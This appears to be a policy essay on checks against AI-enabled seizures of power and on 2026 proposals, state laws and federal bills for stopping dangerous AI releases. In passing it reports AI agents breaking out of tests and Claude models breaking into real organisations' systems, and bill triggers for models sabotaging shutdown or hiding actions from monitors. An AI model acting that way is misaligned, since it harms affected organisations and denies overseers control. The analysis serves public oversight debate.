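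Replacing staff with AI is the most direct threat to human refusal. Suppose an illegal plan needs *n* people, and each would independently refuse with probability *p*. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 92 per cent for 50 people with a 5 per cent chance each. If 50 copies of one model do the work, and all of them respond to the order in the same way, the chance is only 5 per cent. Real officials influence one another, so the human figure is too high, and a leader can replace one person who refuses. Even so, using a single model leaves far fewer chances for someone to object, report the plan or leak it.

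The same calculation supports one of the paper's remedies. If developers trained a model to refuse reliably, every copy would refuse, and a leader could not get around it by replacing one copy with another. The paper proposes that AI companies set rules against helping anyone seize power, including their own executives, and have models audited for secret loyalties. It also wants them to share their most capable systems with several parties, so that no small group has exclusive use of them. Under its proposals, governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, since different models might not all fail in the same way.

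Anthropic gives a similar reason for the clause on seizing power in Claude's constitution, noting that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed the cooperation of many people.

A leader does not have to automate a whole army to weaken resistance to improper orders. Lawyers, analysts and planners often learn of such orders before soldiers do, and office work is easier to automate than infantry, so a government could lose much of its internal resistance while its army still looked the same. Armies consist mostly of people, and no country has enough robots to occupy a city, which is a good reason not to expect an automated coup next year.

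Human refusal may still be worth keeping as a check on emergency powers, even if it is weak, because the stronger checks have failed. A sceptic could also argue that AI would remove little protection, since refusal was never much of a safeguard. The Air Force discharged Hering, McKeon told senators that a president could replace a reluctant commander, and many coups have succeeded with thousands of willing participants.

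The proposed safeguards have their own problems. Auditors may fail to find a well-hidden loyalty. Sharing powerful systems with more parties gives more people the chance to misuse them. Closer government supervision of developers strengthens the executive branch, where a coup might originate. A model that refuses orders could be wrong about the law, or an enemy could trick it into thinking a legitimate defence was illegal.

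In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That safeguard would still allow a system in which the US president gave the order and machines carried out every later step. The president can already give the order without anyone checking his judgement, and such a system would also remove everyone who might refuse to carry it out.

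Training models to refuse also raises the question, already disputed between the Pentagon and Anthropic, of how far a private company may limit an elected government's use of a model. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling in that dispute, a company could lose its defence contracts for training its model to refuse to help with a coup.

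## Proposals for an accountable power to stop a release

The 2026 proposals for stopping the release of dangerous AI models differ mainly in who decides, what that person or body must show, and how soon the developer can appeal. Such a law could repeat the mistake made with national emergency powers by granting a power that nobody can take back in time. Since 1983, Congress has been unable to end an emergency declared by the president without his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

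### The Atlantic Council's three reforms

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, responded to the Fable 5 order with three reforms. It wants the Commerce Department to publish its criteria for restricting a model already in use, and Congress then to put them into law. At a minimum, the criteria would define:

- which capabilities trigger a review
- how a national-security emergency differs from a flaw the developer can patch
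- how much notice a company gets before an order takes effect
- how the company can appeal against an order or get it narrowed

The think tank would also separate testing from enforcement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models under agreements with developers, would carry out safety reviews. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the Fable 5 order, could restrict a model only after a written finding from the center. But the center was underfunded and had no confirmed director, so it would have to grow before it could take on the reviews.

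The last reform would require the executive branch to write a finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a model in an emergency. The commerce and intelligence committees of both houses would receive the finding within 48 hours. The suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence, which a president does not need to renew a national emergency.

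### What the reforms would have changed in June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his order to Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Under the third reform, the committees would have received his written finding by the same time on Sunday. Instead, four House members were still asking on 18 June who had evaluated the model.

Under this limit, the order would have expired on 12 July, but Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June, before the limit would have applied. The limit might still have affected the negotiations, because Anthropic was bargaining without knowing whether the shutdown would last a week or a year. A company that knows when an order will lapse can more easily refuse a bad settlement.

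Lutnick would have had most trouble with the finding of "broad, ongoing harm." Officials were worried about what attackers might do with the flaw, and nobody publicly reported that any had used it. Read literally, the requirement would stop the government from acting until people had already been hurt. That is a strange standard for a safety power, and a better one would depend on how likely the harm is and how large it would be.

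The bureau would also have needed the center's agreement. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers thought the safeguards on Fable 5 were extraordinarily strong. If they already thought so on 12 June, there would have been no order. Whether that would have been good depends on whether they were right.

Three gaps remain. The committees could question Lutnick but not cancel his order, and the proposal sets no deadline for a judge to hear an appeal. The emergency rules cover only models the public already has, so they would not have applied when officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

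The Atlantic Council acknowledges that, under its own plan, companies may stop sharing information with the center if that information can lead to an order. It therefore wants the thresholds for a review not to depend on information that companies volunteer. This helps, but the testing agreements are voluntary, so a company could still refuse to let the center test its models. Compulsory testing would be more reliable.

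### Amodei's call for a power to block

Two days before the order, Dario Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he complained that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. He wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model as it can ground an unsafe aeroplane, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026).

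Anthropic (2026) published the details in a policy framework the same month. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would publish a review of each company's risk report.

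Anthropic gives lawmakers a set of options for blocking a model instead of a single design. An agency could act in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

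The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing more models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

The framework's protections against misuse of the agency's power are more detailed than most. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for every remedy. If they let the agency act alone in an emergency, its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could also forbid the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, require it to treat equally capable models alike, and give developers a fast appeal.

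Forbidding the agency to use its own judgement would make political misuse harder, because an official could not punish a company just by announcing that its model was dangerous. But it would also let the evaluator and the developer determine when the agency could act. The testers who examined Fable 5 before its launch did not find the bypass that Amazon's researchers found within days. Under this option, an agency that learned of such a flaw would have to wait for a new assessment, even if the flaw looked serious.

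Much would therefore depend on who picks the evaluator. Anthropic warns that companies may look for a lenient one, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds address part of that charge because they would give a small start-up no new duties. But a competitor that grew past them would face costs that Anthropic already bears, since Anthropic publishes risk reports anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that the fixed costs of oversight in general weigh least on the largest laboratories, so those laboratories should not write the rules.

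### Anthropic's October bill

In October, Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill. The company said the bill represented its June proposals and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The draft took a cautious option from those Anthropic had offered in June.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, even if it found an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its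 developer's control. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own either.

This bill would almost certainly have prevented the Fable 5 order. Lutnick would have had to show a judge that the bypass was about to cause a disaster, even though other public models could reproduce its results. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that outcome, but the government also has to ask a judge before it can close a dangerous workplace.

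The bill's main weakness is the word "imminent", because a model that gives thousands of people some help with a biological weapon could be extremely dangerous even if no one could say that an attack was close. The bill would also let companies pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. In June, Anthropic had mentioned pooled industry funding as a way to keep evaluators independent.

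Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The article also says the draft would override some state laws, although Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. The draft probably doesn't meet the standard Anthropic set then, which was that the federal regime had to match or exceed the strongest measures in the framework, because only a judge could use the draft's power to stop a release, and the threshold for using it is high.

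### Evaluators who can look but not stop

In his 12 September essay on slowing AI development, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same terms as an employee. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

This kind of access could matter a great deal. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of their tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had the records, and an evaluator working in its offices might have searched them sooner.

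But the evaluators can only warn. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, and Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor has three advantages the evaluators lack. First, the bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who displeases it. Second, everyone knows the steps from a question to a warning to an order. Third, the supervisor can act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

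In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls for a law requiring independent monitors at every AI company. The greatest risk of a voluntary arrangement is that a company withdraws its invitation to the monitors after a critical report, and the law would prevent that. The company would still decide whether to release a model unless the law also gave the monitors, or someone they report to, the power to stop a release.

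### A name, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three stages for establishing an accountable power to stop a release. A laboratory would first publish who can stop what, then later sign a contract giving an outsider the power to stop a release. Legislation would follow. They ask laboratories to take only the first step now, because it reveals nothing about a model's abilities and does not require anyone to slow down.

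The simplest of the plan's three parts is to attach a named person to every consequential decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether it could still undo the decision. The public would see a summary. Objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely. If an executive overrode a warning, the record would show who did it. OpenAI has never made clear who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and such a record would have shown this.

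The plan would also put a supervisor inside each laboratory who could stop three things:

- a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- the release of a model above a stated level of capability
- the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated environment

All the participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, and a laboratory's chief executive could not dismiss the supervisors. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage.

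The paper leaves the rules for using the stop to a later stage but lists what they should contain. They should specify what evidence is required for a stop and how long it lasts. Only the independent body could extend an emergency stop, and the laboratory would have a fast appeal. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act, so that someone could review them. This covers both mistaken stops and mistaken failures to act, although the paper does not specify who would hear the appeal.

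The paper admits that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work abroad. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board also depended on an agreement, and both companies reportedly bypassed it. A laboratory that signed alone would lose time to its competitors, so the paper suggests that the stops take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed. That removes the disadvantage of signing first, but a few companies could delay the scheme by refusing to sign.

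The last part of the proposal is to publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every two months and its only review team needs three months for each. After a year, it has built six models, and the team has finished checking three. The paper calls unresolved findings that carry over into the next model "review debt". A second team would clear this backlog, so a slow check doesn't by itself indicate danger, and a quick one may be careless. Each laboratory would therefore also publish in advance what it must finish checking before it takes the next step.

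### What fifty older mechanisms can show

Rosenbacke and colleagues support their plan with a list of fifty older ways of saying no, checking someone's work or slowing a decision down. They tagged each one by the question it illustrates. By a count of the tags, 14 concern who inside an organisation can say no, 13 concern outside checks, 10 concern pace, 8 illustrate the whole argument and 5 concern why answers should be public. Only 23 of the 50 are tagged for one of the three measures.

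Existing institutions are a useful source of designs. Sweden's Council on Legislation, for example, is a panel of senior judges who publish an opinion on a bill before parliament votes. It cannot block the bill, but a government that ignores the opinion has to do so in public. At Toyota, any worker on a production line can stop it without fear of punishment.

The list is weak evidence because Rosenbacke and colleagues chose mechanisms that illustrated principles they already held, and did not compare organisations that used a mechanism with similar ones that did not. The paper does not report that anyone else checked the tags. Some entries are not mechanisms, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which the paper includes as a warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the examples are illustrative and do not prove that any arrangement would work for AI.

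They also claim that almost every mechanism began as a rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This matters to their case for starting with a single laboratory, but the tags do not record how the mechanisms began. At least one entry does not fit this claim, because the inspections of missile sites under the 1987 arms treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to agree first. A fair test would start with institutions chosen for some other reason, then record how each began and whether it prevented the harm in question.

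### State laws that require reports

American states have passed laws on frontier models faster than Congress, but they have mostly dropped the power to stop a release. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and the state's attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban. The bill would also have required developers to get outside audits and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

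A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less. Leading developers must publish how they follow safety practices and report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to TechBriefly (2025). The law protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, but it does not let the attorney general block a model's release.

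California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let private expert bodies certify models. Certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. A developer that lost its certificate would have lost that defence but could have kept selling the model.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027.

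Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a safety bill for frontier models, shortly before the June executive order, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Business Today says the state rules that Anthropic's draft would displace cover risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. These rules help a state learn about a dangerous model but do not let the state keep it off the market.

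Reporting laws still have some effect on releases, because a company that publishes a safety procedure and then ignores it risks a penalty, and its employees can report the violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California is carrying out SB 53, predicts that the state's choices will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One of its co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is an Anthropic trustee, so the report is not a wholly outside view.

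### The federal bills of December 2026

The trend in Congress has gone the other way. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that were under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table lists them alongside the other measures.

| Measure | Who could stop a model | On what ground | Status |
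|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | a court, at the attorney general's request | unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | nobody | none | in force |
| RAISE Act, New York | nobody | none | takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | imminent catastrophic risk | introduced in July 2026, since revised |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | an incident such as a model resisting shutdown | introduced in July 2026 |
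| Anthropic's draft | a federal judge, at Commerce's request | imminent danger to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | circulated in October 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | the new regulator | no approval | introduced in December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | unacceptable danger | discussion draft |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as putting the Trump administration's informal practice into law.

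Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model unless someone ordered it not to. In the July version, licensed private organisations would assess AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work in an emergency, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could help enforce the rules, as Rep. Trahan's office (2026) explains. The revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards.

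If officials do nothing under the licensing bill, a model stays off the market, so an official who wants to hurt a company can leave its application unanswered. The emergency-power bill lets a model go on sale unless officials act, so an understaffed regulator may miss a dangerous one. Congress could make licence approval automatic after a fixed number of days, which would limit the abuse but let through some models that nobody had finished checking.

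Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against others. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by Rep. Whitesides's office, would only have the government track how well AI systems can develop their successors.

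The main problem with the SAFE AI Act is its timing. Most of it would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the safety standards are among the delayed parts, the secretary would hold the bill's strongest power for about a year and a half without standards to guide its use. Lutnick also had no such standards when he issued his order against Fable 5.

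All three bills also place the power in a department whose head the president can dismiss. A president who wanted to delay a critic's model could pressure the secretary, so Londoño's warning about the government's loosely limited power over AI companies would still apply. But a developer would have a better chance in court than Anthropic had in June, because a judge could ask whether the secretary had ignored the evidence. That would change if Congress exempted these orders from ordinary judicial review, as it did export controls.

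The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security intervene only after a model had misbehaved. The department could act if, for example, a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, or caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. It would have to match the order to the danger, perhaps starting by reducing the model's computing power. The developer would carry out the order, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. These triggers fit the agents that escaped OpenAI's tests better than they fit Fable 5, because people had got around Fable 5's safeguards and the model itself had not resisted anyone.

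An older bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require AI companies to take part in tests run by the Department of Energy before releasing a model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the department could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Requiring approval avoids the flaw in the old legislative veto, since the change fails if Congress does nothing, but it would also make the definition slow to update.

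Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose permanently banning "superintelligence", which would leave officials less discretion. Their summary defines it partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities. Someone would still have to decide when a model had reached that point, and would need to be accountable for that decision.

Whether states could keep stricter laws has been one of the hardest questions. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators discussed blocking some state laws as part of a plan that would involve federal courts when the government wanted to stop a release. None of the three December bills overrides stricter state laws.

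Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. According to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he would not sign new rules.

### What the public has been asked

In all these designs, officials, judges or experts decide. A few companies have asked ordinary people about the rules for AI, though none has let them decide anything about a release.

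In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The group resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a set of rules and trained an experimental model on them. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic decided how much influence the public would have, and that influence was small.

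Meta held a larger exercise the same year with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. More than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States answered the same questions before and after discussing in small groups how chatbots should behave. Meta could use or ignore the results. In September 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on a code of conduct for its models. Open calls for comment tend to attract people who already care about the subject, including competitors and campaigners.

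A law or contract could make the decision of an assembly of randomly chosen citizens binding on whoever decides whether to release a model. Courts already give such citizens binding power, since an official cannot overrule a jury's acquittal. But a jury hears evidence about one past event and can take as long as it needs, whereas a dispute over a release may last a few days and depend on classified tests.

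A citizens' assembly would be more useful before any dispute began, when it could consider how many harmless models a country should be willing to delay in order to stop one dangerous one. Engineers can estimate how likely a disaster is, but they have no special authority on how to weigh that risk against lost medical research or a bankrupt start-up. Citizens could spend several weekends on the question, and the law could require the regulator to adopt their answer or explain publicly why it had not, which would give the public some influence even if the answer was not binding.

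### Users abroad

An American assembly would still leave out most of the people who use American models. So would the Atlantic Council's reforms, which would send the written finding only to committees of Congress. Three days after Lutnick's order, Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) discussed it in Shanghai alongside Amodei's policy essay. Foreign experts could analyse the decision, but they had no official to take an objection to.

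Giving foreign users a vote on American security decisions is unrealistic, and warning their governments in advance could reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Smaller changes are more plausible. Congress could require each order to include an estimate of its effect on users abroad, or exempt allied safety institutes from such orders so that Britain's institute would not again lose access to a model it was testing. Meta's exercise also suggests that a company can consult people from several countries about its rules.

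The AI Kill Switch Act would give foreign users the most practical help. Developers would have to notify affected users where possible, and the government could require developers to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. A clinic in Nairobi would have no more say over the order than it had in June, but its software would be more likely to keep working.
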